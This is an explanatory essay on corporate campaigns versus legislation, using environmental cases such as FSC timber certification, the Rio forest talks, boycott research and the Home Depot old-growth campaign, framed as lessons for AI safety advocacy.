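# Campaigning against companies or for laws: what environmental campaigns show, and what it means for AI safety

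## Two ways to change what companies do

Campaigners who want to change what a company does can pressure it directly, through publicity, protest, boycotts or its own customers, and stop when it agrees. Or they can ask a legislature, regulator or court for a rule that the company must obey whether or not it agrees. Environmental groups have used both methods for decades, on issues including timber, fish and the clearing of the Amazon. Groups worried about artificial intelligence now face the same choice, with a much shorter record to learn from. Their targets are a handful of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

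The first route is called *private politics*, a term that the political economist David Baron introduced. Baron's *Private Politics* (2003) defines it as people trying to further their interests by imposing their will on others, without relying on lawmaking or the courts. A group that organises ten thousand shoppers to make a paper company stop logging is engaged in private politics, but a shopper who just prefers recycled paper is not. *Public politics* works through public institutions, which Baron and Diermeier's *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2005) lists as legislatures, executive agencies and courts. Many organisations do both. A *corporate campaign* is a form of private politics in which an organised group presses a named company to meet a stated demand.

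Friends of the Earth in Britain demanded that shops sell tropical timber only if it came from well-managed forests. Its *Good Wood Guide* of 1987 sorted hundreds of dealers and retailers by their use of tropical timber, and listed the home-improvement chain B&Q among those "contributing to the destruction of tropical rainforests". In May 1990 B&Q decided to remove all environmental labels from its timber until there was a single credible one, and in August 1991 it launched a timber buying policy. These dates come from Synnott (2005), *Some notes on the early years of FSC*, a memoir by the forester who became the first head of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which runs the best-known forest label. He traces the decision on labels to B&Q's talks with a small timber importer, so the guide was at most part of the cause.

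In 1992 the Austrian parliament took up much the same demand, restricting imports of tropical timber that did not meet certain conditions of forest management. The law applied to every importer in the country, whereas B&Q's policy covered only B&Q. But the law did not last, for one of several reasons that had already led campaigners to target retailers.

### Why environmental groups turned to companies

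Friends of the Earth had tried public politics first. In 1985, two years before it published its guide, it proposed a European directive or regulation linking the timber trade to conservation. American groups also turned from legislatures to companies. Baron and Diermeier write that many activists had concluded that public politics was "too easily blocked", and they quote Michael Brune of the Rainforest Action Network: "Companies were more responsive to public opinion than certain legislatures were." When the Sierra Club failed to get tighter fuel-economy standards through the US Senate, its director announced that it would go to the customers instead. The shift began when the 1970s wave of American social regulation started to wane, according to *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism*.

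Brune and the Sierra Club's director were speaking in the early 2000s and had campaigns to promote, so what they said calls for some caution. A blocked Senate also explains an American campaign about American cars better than it explains a British campaign about Malaysian trees.

In the tropics the laws often existed already but were not enforced. Synnott had worked in forestry since the 1960s and watched working management systems collapse in one country after another. In Sabah, Malaysia, he heard in 1979 that officials were keeping a new forest inventory confidential so that ministers could bid for the most valuable blocks first. In 1988 the International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO), a body of timber-producing and timber-consuming governments, commissioned a survey of tropical moist forest. It found about 200,000 hectares under management for sustained timber yield in total across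 the member countries examined, an area the survey called negligible. Synnott wrote the chapter on tropical America, so he is not a neutral judge of the survey's quality, but ITTO welcomed it.

Campaigners in London had some influence over the people who bought the timber, but no votes to withhold from a minister in Sabah. Friends of the Earth also sought support from governments, and in November 1989 the British delegation presented its proposal for a study of timber labelling to ITTO. Malaysia strongly opposed it, supported by Indonesia and Cameroon, and the British removed every mention of certification and labelling from the stated objectives. (*Certification* is an auditor's check that a producer meets a published standard.) Synnott recalls that the people who wanted certification then decided they would have to do it themselves.

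Importing countries could, in principle, have acted alone by banning badly produced timber, but trade law was an obstacle. Planks from ruined and well-kept forests look the same, so such a ban would have been a process standard, a rule about how a product is made rather than what it is. *Why Is There No International Forestry Law?* (Lipschutz 2000) argues that a state which set process standards for imported timber risked being found in breach of world trade rules. Austria's law was soon challenged under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed trade in goods, and the government rescinded it. Austria then gave roughly $1.2 million from the programme to the new FSC, as *Certified Globalization* (Bartley 2004) recounts. Trade treaties bind states and don't require shops to stock anything, so B&Q could refuse any timber it liked.

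### The treaty that failed at Rio

A binding forest treaty would have dealt with most of this at once, by giving producing countries a common duty and importing countries a legal basis for trade measures. Governments had a chance to agree on one at the United Nations Conference on Environment and Development, the "Earth Summit", in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992.

The proposal for a forest convention came in June 1990 from an independent review of an international forestry aid programme, according to Lanly's *Forestry issues at the United Nations conference on environment and development*. India Environment Portal's *Echoing Bush`s call* (1992) reports that Northern environmental groups, including the Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth and the World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF), pushed their governments to adopt it. Northern governments took it up, but the G77, the bloc of developing countries,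 resisted, led by Malaysia and India. Tropical countries tried to bargain, offering some forest conservation in return for money and technology (Humphreys, 1994).

The resisting governments' objection had some force. They argued that industrialised countries had logged much of their own forest and were in no position to dictate what happened to the rest of the world's, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Earth Summit's Forest Treaty Is Pruned Back*. The United States wanted stronger wording on forests, but it had just kept firm targets out of the climate treaty and refused to sign the treaty on biological diversity. The newspaper reported that this record hurt the US position in the forest negotiations.

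The draft reached Rio with 73 pairs of brackets around wording that negotiators had not agreed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–14 June 1992* (1992). The main committee ran out of time at six in the morning on 11 June with forests still unsettled, and ministers completed the negotiations. The official title of the final text begins "Non-legally binding" (United Nations, 1992). One article affirms each state's "sovereign and inalienable right" to use its forests, including by converting them to other uses. On a future treaty, governments undertook to "consider the need for and the feasibility of" further arrangements. Earth Negotiations Bulletin observed that Malaysia could say it had resisted the North, while the North could claim a small step towards a convention.

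Lipschutz thinks the failure to agree a forest treaty was due not only to bad diplomacy but also to domestic interests. States built their forestry systems to produce timber and revenue, which created domestic industries with a concentrated interest in more logging. The other benefits of a forest, such as clean water, habitat and stored carbon, are spread thinly over people who mostly do not lobby for them. Later events lend him some support. Down To Earth reported that at a later round of UN talks, Malaysia and Indonesia wanted a convention and the United States was no longer keen on a binding one. Important governments had changed sides, but by 2000, when Lipschutz was writing, there was still no treaty.

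The failure of the treaty at Rio seems to have put large organisations behind a forest certification scheme that already existed. Synnott helped to draft the first labelling proposal in 1988. By his chronology, a meeting in San Francisco had agreed the outline of the FSC by April 1991, and a second meeting in Washington elected an interim board in March 1992, three months before the summit. Bartley writes that WWF and other groups made certification a core project mainly after Rio. Many accounts make Rio the origin of private forest rules, which doesn't quite fit these dates. FSC's *Our History* starts the story there, and Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007), in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*, write that the treaty's failure led many leading environmental groups to promote certification.

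### Private rules and public law

Rules of this sort are *private governance*, meaning that companies, campaign groups or both write, check and enforce them, rather than a state. States may still help, as when the Austrian, Dutch and Swiss governments gave money to the FSC.

People worried early on about how private rules would affect public ones. Private rules *crowd out* public law when they make it less likely or weaker, and *complement* it when they make it more likely, stronger or easier to enforce. Lipschutz quotes the legal scholar Errol Meidinger, who thought that private programmes "may change or even displace" government ones. Bartley thought it more likely that the two would go on interacting in complicated ways, though he feared that governments would end up merely assisting private schemes. Neither writer had measured whether private rules more often crowd out law or complement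 it.

### What each route has to build

A private campaign needs five things in sequence: pressure, a promise, a written rule, a check and a sanction. The pressure hurts a company that refuses to change, and it stops when the company promises to do so. Somebody then has to turn the promise into a rule precise enough to tell whether the company has broken it, somebody has to check, and the company has to face a penalty if it has.

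Friends of the Earth could put pressure on companies in 1987 but had no usable rule. It awarded a Seal of Approval to businesses in its guide without any criteria for measuring sustainability, and many earned it by selling no tropical timber, regardless of what had happened to the temperate forests that supplied them. The group dropped the seal in 1990. That same year the Rainforest Alliance, a New York group, supplied an early version of the check when it classed the state plantations of Java as well managed. Synnott calls this the first third-party certification of forest management. The criteria had large gaps, and he writes that the Java decision "led to some grief afterwards". The sanction for breaking a promise might be a lost label, a cancelled contract or more bad publicity. Each depends on an auditor, buyer or campaigner who is still willing to act years after the promise made the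 news.

For a law to work, lawmakers have to take up the issue and pass a statute, an agency has to turn it into working rules and enforce them through inspections and penalties, and the law has to survive any challenge in court. The Austrian import law passed but fell to a legal challenge. Bolivia had forestry regulations and an administration, but enforcement failed. Synnott was discussing those difficulties with a very senior official in La Paz when a young woman came in to ask about permits to export alligator skins, although there was a strict hunting ban. The official told her it was "quite impossible", then corrected himself to "difficult" and arranged to meet her the next day.

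When a law works, it binds companies that never promised anything, including those no campaign could embarrass. In 1991, the owner of a Bolivian logging company told Synnott that he bitterly opposed certification, and he was not going to adopt it voluntarily. His company was cutting its accessible mahogany as fast as it could.

### Five tests

Five questions make the two routes comparable.

1. Can it be won? Famous victories are a poor guide, because people remember the boycotts that worked. Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, suspects that complete data would show most of them failing. He also points to an error in the other direction: some firms change their policies early so as not to become targets, much as the US Congress rewrites bills that it expects the president to veto, and a count of campaigns misses those firms entirely.

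2. Does it change conduct? A promise and a statute are both only text. To know whether either one kept trees standing, a researcher needs a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without it.

3. How much of the harm does it cover? In 2000 Greenpeace pressed Coca-Cola to stop using hydrofluorocarbons, gases that warm the climate, in its drinks machines, and the company agreed to phase them out by 2004. As Baron notes, Greenpeace could have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress for a ban. A ban would have caught Pepsi's machines too, but only inside one country. Either way there may be *leakage*, the movement of the harmful activity to places, producers or buyers that the rule does not reach.

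4. How long does it last? Friends of the Earth's seal survived for three years, and Austria's import law for less time than that. Companies change owners and governments lose elections, so a rule that worked in its first year may be gone by its tenth.

5. Who had a say? Malaysia and India raised this at Rio, against governments. It applies to private schemes as well. In March 1992 the World Rainforest Movement, an advocacy network, called it "bizarre in the extreme" to invite large-scale loggers into talks on the new forest label, while WWF's British branch saw no reason to shut large producers out. Nobody had elected either of them to settle the matter.

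## Choosing a company to press, and predicting when it will give way

Campaign groups can afford very few targets. In the early 2000s the Rainforest Action Network (RAN) had an annual budget of $2 million to $2.5 million. It expected a campaign against one company to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, so it planned on no more than three at a time. These figures come from a paper by Baron and Diermeier, which also models when a company will give way. Their model includes a campaign group and a company but no regulator, which a later model by Egorov and Harstad adds.

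### The offer and the answer

The group makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer with three parts. It demands a practice, xD. It promises a reward, r, if the company agrees, such as public praise or a seal of approval. And it threatens a harm, h, if the company refuses. The company's current practice is x₀, and π(x) is its profit when it follows practice x. Conceding costs money, so π(xD) is lower than π(x₀). The company concedes if

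π(xD) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

The left side is what the company earns by agreeing, and the right side is what it earns by refusing. So it agrees when the cost of agreeing, π(x₀) − π(xD), is at most r + h.

This assumes the company is sure the group will follow through. In a footnote, Baron and Diermeier add s, the probability that the group can raise the money to do so. The company then concedes if the cost is no more than s × (r + h).

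An invented furniture chain has sales of $500 million a year. Campaigners want it to stop buying timber from a certain forest, and replacement timber would cost an extra $4 million a year. A campaign would drive away 5% of its sales, or $25 million. The chain would have kept 40 cents of each of those dollars as profit, so it would lose $10 million. It thinks there is an even chance that the campaign will happen, and there is no reward for agreeing. Refusing therefore costs it $5 million on average and agreeing costs $4 million, so it agrees, though small changes to the company would reverse that decision.

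| Invented company | Sales lost in a campaign | Profit lost per dollar of sales | Believed chance of a campaign | Expected damage | Answer to a $4m demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known chain | $25m | 40 cents | 50% | $5m | Agrees |
| Wholesaler that shoppers have never heard of | $5m | 40 cents | 50% | $1m | Refuses |
| Well-known chain with thin margins | $25m | 20 cents | 50% | $2.5m | Refuses |
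| Well-known chain that doubts the threat | $25m | 40 cents | 30% | $3m | Refuses |

The chain with thin margins loses less money with each customer who leaves, so it is harder to pressure. A reward such as a seal could make up the difference, and one worth $3 million to that chain would bring it just to the point of agreeing. A campaign that cuts sales by 5% would be severe but possible. Soule (2021), arguing the "yes" side in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors*, reports a fall of 4.7% after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s.

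The model covers only one period, but the chain pays more for timber every year, even after the campaign ends. Over five years the concession costs $20 million, so the group has to be able to resume its campaign.

### What the group wants in a target

The group has its own sum to do. It expects to gain

p × [v(xD) − c(r)] + (1 − p) × [v(x₀) − g(h)]

Here p is the probability that the company is responsive, meaning that it weighs up the offer as above, and 1 − p is the probability that it refuses on principle. v(x) is the value the group places on a practice, and c(r) and g(h) are what it spends to deliver the reward and the harm. The group pays for the reward only if the company agrees, and for the harm only if the company refuses. A big threat against a company that will probably give in therefore has a low expected cost, because the group will probably never have to carry it out. If rewards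 and harms cost the same to deliver and p is 0.8, the best campaign in Baron and Diermeier's worked version threatens four times as much harm as it promises reward. Baron and Diermeier note that a campaign leaves the company worse off whether it agrees or refuses, and call it "similar to extortion".

A good target, then, is easy to harm, easy to change and likely to agree. When RAN wanted to press an American carmaker about climate change, it chose Ford, even though General Motors had opposed climate measures more. Ford had one prominent brand, while General Motors had nine. Ford's chairman had supported environmental causes, other groups were already pressing the company, and its fleet had the worst fuel economy of the American carmakers.

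Companies can work this out too, which gives them a reason to look stubborn. Seeming soft attracts larger demands, so a company may fight shareholder resolutions or sue a regulator to appear tough. In that case, campaigning makes it behave worse. Improving early is also risky unless the company trusts the group to leave it alone afterwards, because the group may treat the improvement as the starting point for its next demand.

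### Pressing a shop to reach its suppliers

A pulp mill doesn't sell to the public, so campaigners can't drive away its shoppers, but they can threaten to drive away those of the retailers it supplies. For this reason, RAN went to Home Depot and other retailers before it went to the loggers who supplied them. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) describes a similar case in office paper. The American chain Staples stopped buying from an Asian paper company accused of deforestation in Indonesia, and resumed only after the supplier agreed to a forest preservation pledge. A retailer in this position has a lot to lose from a campaign and can concede easily, since it can buy elsewhere. The supplier then loses a customer, a harm that protesters could not have inflicted on it directly.

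Some evidence suggests that suppliers do change. *Private Politics and Public Interest* (Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, 2014) cites a study by Harrison and Scorse of Indonesian clothing and footwear factories. Wages at suppliers to brands such as Nike and Adidas rose by 30% compared with domestic manufacturers in the same sector, with no detectable loss of jobs. But much depends on who else is buying, because a mill that can sell the same paper to a customer with no brand to protect loses little when Staples stops buying.

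### Radicals and moderates

A company threatened with a campaign may prefer to settle with a group other than the one threatening it. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) models confrontational groups, which threaten campaigns, and cooperative groups, which offer companies expertise and respectability. The greater the threat, the harder companies compete to work with cooperative groups, and the more those groups can ask of them. Sociologists call this the *radical flank effect*, a term they also use for the slightly different idea that extremists make moderates look more appealing. If the threat is too weak to make companies concede, the cooperative groups in Baron's model work with socially responsible companies, and the confrontational groups campaign against those that care only about profit. The cooperative groups also have a reason to help fund the confrontational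 groups' campaign.

Baron, Neale and Rao turned this into an online game about internet privacy. Some players ran one of two advertising technology firms, one with a basic privacy policy and one with none. Others played a cooperative group that could work with only one firm, or a confrontational group that would attack the other. The greater the threatened harm, the more the firms offered the cooperative group. Both groups treated the firm that already had a policy more leniently, and players did shift resources from the cooperative group to the confrontational one. The researchers meant the game to measure these tendencies, not to test the theory. Unlike real managers, the players running firms had no shareholders to answer to.

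In practice, one donor may fund both a radical group and a moderate one. In 2013 the Tides Foundation gave $97,000 to RAN and over $100,000 to the Environmental Defense Fund, which works so closely with Walmart that it opened an office in the company's home town. Sometimes one group both cooperates with a company and campaigns against it. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years, then fell out with it in 2009 over how to slaughter chickens and launched a "McCruelty" campaign. Being linked to radicals can also hurt a group, an effect that is not in the model. Critics have suggested in congressional hearings that PETA supports a periodical affiliated with the Animal Liberation Front, a more extreme organisation.

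### What happened in real campaigns

Baron and Diermeier wrote in 2005 that there were no systematic studies of activist campaigns. *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action* (Eesley and Lenox, 2006) examined when firms respond positively to outside groups. *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) tested its own model on environmental campaigns against American firms from 1988 to 2003. Boston College's *What drives firm response to stakeholders* summarises research of this kind. Firms have responded more often when the group had more money, when the public seemed to find the request legitimate, and when the group targeted several companies. The first two findings fit the model well, since money makes a group's threat believable and public sympathy makes the threatened action more damaging to the firm.

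The clearest numbers come from boycotts. King (2008) argued in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* that boycotts work indirectly, by threatening a company's resources. According to the Kellogg School of Management, his data cover 177 firms targeted in 133 boycotts that caught the attention of five national newspapers between 1990 and 2005. The Scholars Strategy Network reports that a quarter of boycotted firms conceded, and that those most likely to concede were getting a lot of bad press and had reputations that were already in decline. Share prices fell even when shoppers kept buying. They dropped by an average of 0.5% after the announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott went on.

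Abito and colleagues suggest why companies with damaged reputations concede. If each improvement in reputation is worth less than the last, a company with a poor reputation gains more by improving it than an admired company does, so it will spend more on the problem.

McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, found nearly the same success rate in a different sample. They followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009 and counted 210 boycotts, of which 22.4% ended in a concession. Both studies include only boycotts that made the news. News coverage helps boycotts succeed, so the rate for all boycotts is probably lower, though both studies also miss the companies that gave in early.

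McDonnell and colleagues also recorded how each company handled shareholder proposals on social issues. It could agree to a proposal, put it to a vote, or ask the US financial regulator for permission to leave it out. The companies that fought proposals faced the most boycotts, an average of 0.22 a year, against 0.08 for the companies that tended to agree. Under the model, campaigners would have targeted the agreeable companies. But the resistant companies were larger and more often in the news, and perhaps groups care more about whether a company is well known than whether it is likely to concede. Or constant attacks may make companies more resistant.

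Repeated targeting did seem to make companies give way a little. By the reported coefficients, each extra boycott or proposal in a year raised the odds that a company would publish its first social responsibility report the next year by about 16%, and the odds that it would set up a board committee on social responsibility by about 26%. The first estimate is less than twice its standard error, so it may be due to chance. Companies that took either step then became more receptive to shareholder proposals than similar companies that had not. The gap was 0.23 on a scale from −1 (the company fights every proposal) to +1 (it agrees to them all), and most of the gap remained four years later.

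More than half of that gap arose because the comparison companies became less receptive, by 0.15, so the companies with new reports and committees had not changed very much themselves. Their outside ratings for social responsibility also did not rise detectably relative to the others. McDonnell and colleagues use that result to argue that the new reports and committees caused the change in receptiveness, rather than a general turn towards good behaviour. It also means that the companies became more receptive without any measurable improvement in how they behaved.

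The evidence conflicts on how many companies a campaign should press at once. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King's research supports choosing a single, high-profile target, but according to the Boston College summary, firms respond better when a group targets several. Both could be right if a group attacks one company in public while its rivals know that they are next. Drivers can easily avoid one brand of petrol but can hardly avoid them all, which is a reason to choose a single target. But a company that concedes alone is at a disadvantage to its competitors, which is a reason to press them too. Citigroup resisted RAN's campaign over its loans to environmentally damaging projects for three years. After it gave in, its chief executive offered to telephone Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, RAN's next targets, and urge them to do the same. Bank of America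 conceded at once, and JP Morgan Chase held out for a year.

### Where the approach fails

If neither a company nor any of its customers or lenders has a public reputation to damage, campaigners can still try its investors. Eesley, Decelles and Lenox (2021), in *Through the Mud or in the Boardroom*, found that protests and boycotts are associated with media attention, while lawsuits and shareholder votes are associated with investors' perceptions of risk. Both kinds of tactic may fail against a private company that sells to other obscure companies.

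The model fits state-owned firms badly because it assumes that the company wants profit. A minister who controls a state mining company may care more about jobs, revenue or not appearing to yield to foreigners, and can cover the company's losses from the public budget. The boycott figures above are of little use here because they mostly describe large American corporations.

A company may refuse a demand that threatens its core business even if it knows a campaign will follow. The invented furniture chain, for example, would refuse a demand that cost it $60 million even if it were certain to face the $10 million campaign. PETA's campaigns against animal testing succeeded with cosmetics firms and failed with pharmaceutical companies. Baron and Diermeier attribute this to how easily the public can take part, and people can certainly switch cosmetics more easily than heart medicine. But drug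 companies also needed animal tests to get their products approved, so the same demand would have cost them far more. Ford had pledged to improve the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25% by 2005, but abandoned the goal when demand for large ones surged.

A company's promise is worth little if campaigners can't tell whether it is being kept. If the furniture chain agreed to the $4 million demand and then quietly went back to the old timber, with only a 50% chance of being noticed, the expected damage from cheating would fall from $5 million to $2.5 million. That is less than the $4 million cost of complying, so the chain would gain by cheating. RAN wanted legally enforceable agreements, but no target would sign one. Citigroup instead agreed to publish an annual report and give RAN confidential data every quarter. More than 70 companies, mostly European retail brands, did sign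 a binding agreement on factory safety in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,000 garment workers. Most American retailers joined a voluntary scheme instead.

A company may also respond to a boycott in the way McDonnell and King describe, by advertising its good works, which protects its image without addressing the complaint. King has wondered whether so many companies now face campaigns that each campaign gets less attention, in which case a target might do better to wait for the campaign to end.

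### A checklist for choosing a target

1. Who would desert the company if the campaign succeeded in the press? If the answer is nobody, look for a customer, lender or investor with more to lose.
2. What would the demand cost the company over five years, and does that exceed any damage the group could do? If so, ask for less or go to lawmakers.
3. Can the group pay for three years of campaigning, and does the company know it?
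4. Is the company's reputation already in trouble, and will national newspapers cover the story?
5. Which competitors come next? Tell the first target, so that it does not expect to bear the cost alone for long.
6. Is there a more moderate group that the company could settle with, and would that group hold out for the same demand?
7. How would an outsider discover a broken promise? Get the reporting terms agreed before calling off the campaign.
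8. Does whoever makes the decision care about profit? If a government owns the company, find out what the minister wants.

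## Pressing retailers over old-growth timber

Before RAN targeted Home Depot, campaigners in British Columbia had tried to pressure MacMillan Bloedel, the province's dominant logging company, through its foreign customers. They were fighting over Clayoquot Sound, on the west coast of Vancouver Island, where the company had licences to cut some of the last unlogged temperate rainforest on Earth. Environmental groups call forest that has never been commercially logged *old growth*.

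### Clayoquot Sound

The first fight there was over Meares Island, across the harbour from the town of Tofino. In November 1983 the province gave MacMillan Bloedel permission to log 90% of the island. Harry Tieleman, who owned a petrol station in Tofino, bought a hundred shares in the company so that he could propose at its 1984 annual meeting that it leave the island alone, but he lost the vote. The Tla-o-qui-aht and Ahousaht First Nations, two of the indigenous peoples of the Sound, went to court and claimed title to the land. In March 1985 the province's Court of Appeal halted all logging on Meares until their claims were settled, according to KnowBC's *The War in the Woods*.

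That injunction protected only one island. In 1993 the province decided to allow logging in 74% of the Sound's productive ancient forest, according to Friends of Clayoquot Sound, a Tofino campaign group. About 12,000 people joined protests that summer, including daily blockades of a bridge on the logging route, and police arrested 856 of them. *Baby Stumpy and the War in the Woods* (Stefanick, 2001) describes the protests as the largest act of civil disobedience in Canadian history.

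The arrests brought publicity but not majority support. In a poll cited in the encyclopaedia entry *Clayoquot Sound*, 57% of respondents opposed the blockades and 35% supported them. At about the same time, the Nuu-chah-nulth Tribal Council, which represents First Nations in the area, announced that it would not support any decision that excluded logging. The campaigners therefore had good reason to look for support abroad.

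Five months before the mass arrests, two Tofino activists, Garth Lenz and Valerie Langer, had flown to Europe to ask organisations in Britain, Germany and Austria to press big buyers to cancel their contracts for British Columbian paper, according to the Ancient Forest Alliance. After the arrests, environmentalists toured Canada and Europe with the stump of a 390-year-old red cedar. Langer told The World (2016) that customers cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, though this is a campaigner's figure and MacMillan Bloedel may have resold some of the wood elsewhere. But firms including Scott Paper, Walmart and Home Depot announced that they would stop buying old-growth wood from unsustainable logging.

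The World reports that the province eventually agreed to halt logging in the Sound, though Stefanick dates an agreement over logging there as late as 1999. Before then, the industry had adopted its opponents' tactics. In June 1997 forestry workers kept two Greenpeace ships from leaving Vancouver harbour for a week, and in July about 200 loggers and family members blockaded an old logging road to stop environmentalists from using the forest to train for blockades.

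In 1998 MacMillan Bloedel promised to phase out clear-cutting, the felling of every tree in an area, over five years. It would instead leave some trees standing wherever it logged. The promise covered only how the company logged, so it did not protect any particular valley. The American company Weyerhaeuser then took over MacMillan Bloedel and became responsible for keeping the promise.

### The campaign against Home Depot

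Home Depot was the largest lumber retailer in the world, with more than 1,000 stores. BuildingGreen's *Home Depot Commits to Good Wood* (1999) put its share at close to 10% of the world's lumber, while *Felling the Lumbering Giants*, by Krill, who worked for RAN, put it at 10% of the American market. The company later gave a figure of less than 1% of all the wood cut worldwide, although that total presumably includes firewood and pulp.

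RAN, Greenpeace and the American Lands Alliance wanted Home Depot to stop selling all old-growth wood. According to a RAN notice in Awareness Magazine's *News from Rainforest Action Network*, the chain, which then had 536 stores, had already agreed to stop buying old-growth redwood after RAN's members sent it thousands of letters. But the protests of October 1998 began partly because Home Depot had not kept a promise it had made about old growth a year earlier, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network gets Home Depot to stop buying old growth wood*.

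Over the next ten months activists picketed 150 stores. Some abseiled from the roofs or chained themselves to piles of old-growth wood, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *'Good wood' labeling*. Rainforest Relief, a small New York group, led customers and journalists down the aisles on "Dead Rainforest Tours", pointing out which products came from which forests. These tours were useful because the company had said it sold too many items to identify the old growth among them. Herrera's *RAN30*, RAN's own history, lists more than 600 demonstrations, 250,000 letters, calls, faxes and emails, national advertising, and support from bands such as REM.

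Investors also pressed Home Depot, though less forcefully. In May 1999, the fund manager Trillium Asset Management and the As You Sow Foundation put a resolution to Home Depot's annual meeting asking the company to phase out sales of old-growth timber. The resolution won 11% of the vote.

On 26 August 1999, at Home Depot's twentieth-anniversary celebration, its chief executive, Arthur Blank, gave in to the campaign. He said the company would "eliminate from our stores wood from endangered areas" by the end of 2002. The pledge covered "certain lauan, redwood and cedar products" (lauan is a tropical hardwood used in doors), and the company would also "give preference to 'certified' wood". Grist reported that Home Depot would absorb any extra cost rather than raise prices.

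Blank's promise did not match the campaigners' demand for an end to old-growth sales, but RAN stopped its protests anyway. The anti-Home Depot campaigner Norman (1999) pointed out within days, in *Home Depot's Old Promises/Old Growth*, that "endangered areas" had no definition. "Certain" products might mean most of them or very few, and the promise stated a preference without setting a quota. BuildingGreen called the commitment "major—if somewhat vague".

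Rivals HomeBase and Wickes Lumber soon made similar promises, and by early 2000 Lowe's, Menards, 84 Lumber and Lanoga had also pledged to phase out old growth. Herrera puts the seven companies' combined sales of wood products at nearly $20 billion a year. Lowe's published its policy in August 2000, and as written it was more precise than Home Depot's. According to BuildingGreen's *Lowe's Releases Statement on Wood Purchasing Policies*, the policy aimed to identify ancient forests and stop buying from them, discouraged turning native forest into plantations, and named FSC as its preferred label.

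These rivals had not faced 600 demonstrations, but they may have changed early to avoid becoming targets. That effect may be larger than that of the campaigns themselves, according to *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism*.

### What the promise changed

When the deadline came, the two sides disagreed about whether Home Depot had met it. In January 2003 the company sent out a progress report by a non-profit research firm it had hired. Home Depot had cut its purchases of Indonesian lauan by 70% but did not intend to stop buying the wood. Ron Jarvis, the vice-president in charge, argued that Blank had only ever promised to drop certain species, and that Indonesian loggers would have more reason to improve if Home Depot remained a customer. In *Home Depot retooling timber policy* (Weber, 2003), RAN's Michael Brune said that the company had broken its word and that protests could start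 again. In the same week his colleague Jennifer Krill told Reuters that RAN was "really impressed" by the company's progress, though she added that it had not yet shifted the wider industry. The promise was so loosely worded that even two RAN colleagues could reach nearly opposite conclusions from the same report.

The Reuters story, which IATP (2003), an American farm and trade policy group, republished, gives some idea of the scale. Home Depot had bought $20 million of FSC-certified products in 1999 and more than $200 million in 2002, and the number of suppliers providing them had grown from five to 40. But it was selling about $5 billion of wood products a year, so the certified purchases came to roughly 4% of that. (The true share was somewhat higher, because the first figure is what Home Depot paid and the second is what its customers paid.)

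Twenty years later that share had hardly changed. Home Depot surveyed its suppliers about the wood it bought in fiscal 2022, and 4.2% of it was sold as FSC-certified, according to the company's *Sustainable Forestry Report* (2024). The share certified under any label was 61.6%, but that includes labels such as the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the timber industry set up and many environmentalists trust less. The 2002 figure is based on dollars and the 4.2% figure on volume, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign of steady growth after the initial surge.

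Home Depot wrote in its *Wood Purchasing Policy* (2022) that carrying out the policy had initially meant "making minor changes to our wood supply chain", and that its mix of source countries had stayed about the same from 1999 to 2020. About 94% of its wood came from North America or from South American plantations, so a promise mainly about tropical forests could affect only a small part of its supply.

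A retailer can change which forests its wood comes from without changing the mix of countries it buys from. Home Depot moved more than 90% of its cedar purchases to American forests that were growing back after earlier logging, and more than 80% of the lauan in its doors to what it called more sustainable sources. It also replaced its mahogany spirit levels and its carpenters' pencils, though these two changes cannot have saved many trees.

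Home Depot may have done more good by getting suppliers to negotiate than by changing its own orders. It brokered six months of talks between Chilean logging companies and American environmental groups, and the companies agreed to stop logging native forest and to have their plantations certified to FSC standards. This account comes from *Home Depot's Endangered Forest Policy* (2004) by Trillium Asset Management, which had filed the 1999 resolution and called the outcome a major victory. Todd Paglia of the campaign group ForestEthics also said that Home Depot "used its leverage very effectively". By then Home Depot had cut its Indonesian purchases by more than 85%, and Trillium reported that the retailer could trace the origin and species of every wood product it sold.

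Some suppliers resisted instead. Large forest companies pressed Home Depot to prefer the industry's own label as well. Home Depot refused, and pressure from the chain and others led the industry to tighten that label's rules.

### The dispute up to 2026

In 2017 Home Depot announced a much firmer rule, under which it would accept wood from the Amazon and Congo basins only if it was FSC-certified. It later extended the rule to Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands. Compliance was easy to check, but the rule required little change from the company. Less than 1% of its wood products came from the two basins, according to AlbanyCEO's *The Home Depot Strengthens Forestry Protection and Improves Chemical Standards* (2017).

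Home Depot seems to have broken even this rule. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that uses undercover investigators, traced okoume, a tropical hardwood, from Equatorial Guinea and the Republic of Congo to Chinese mills that peeled it into veneer. Factories in China, Malaysia and Thailand glued the veneer onto panels, and the American manufacturer Jeld-Wen made the panels into doors for Home Depot. EIA's *The Dictator's Door* (2023) estimates that Americans bought at least 1.2 million doors between 2017 and 2022 that very probably contained illegal okoume. Home Depot had told its shareholders in official filings that it required certification for Congo basin wood, but according to EIA's *Failing the Forest* (2024), none of the okoume in the doors could have come from an FSC-certified forest.

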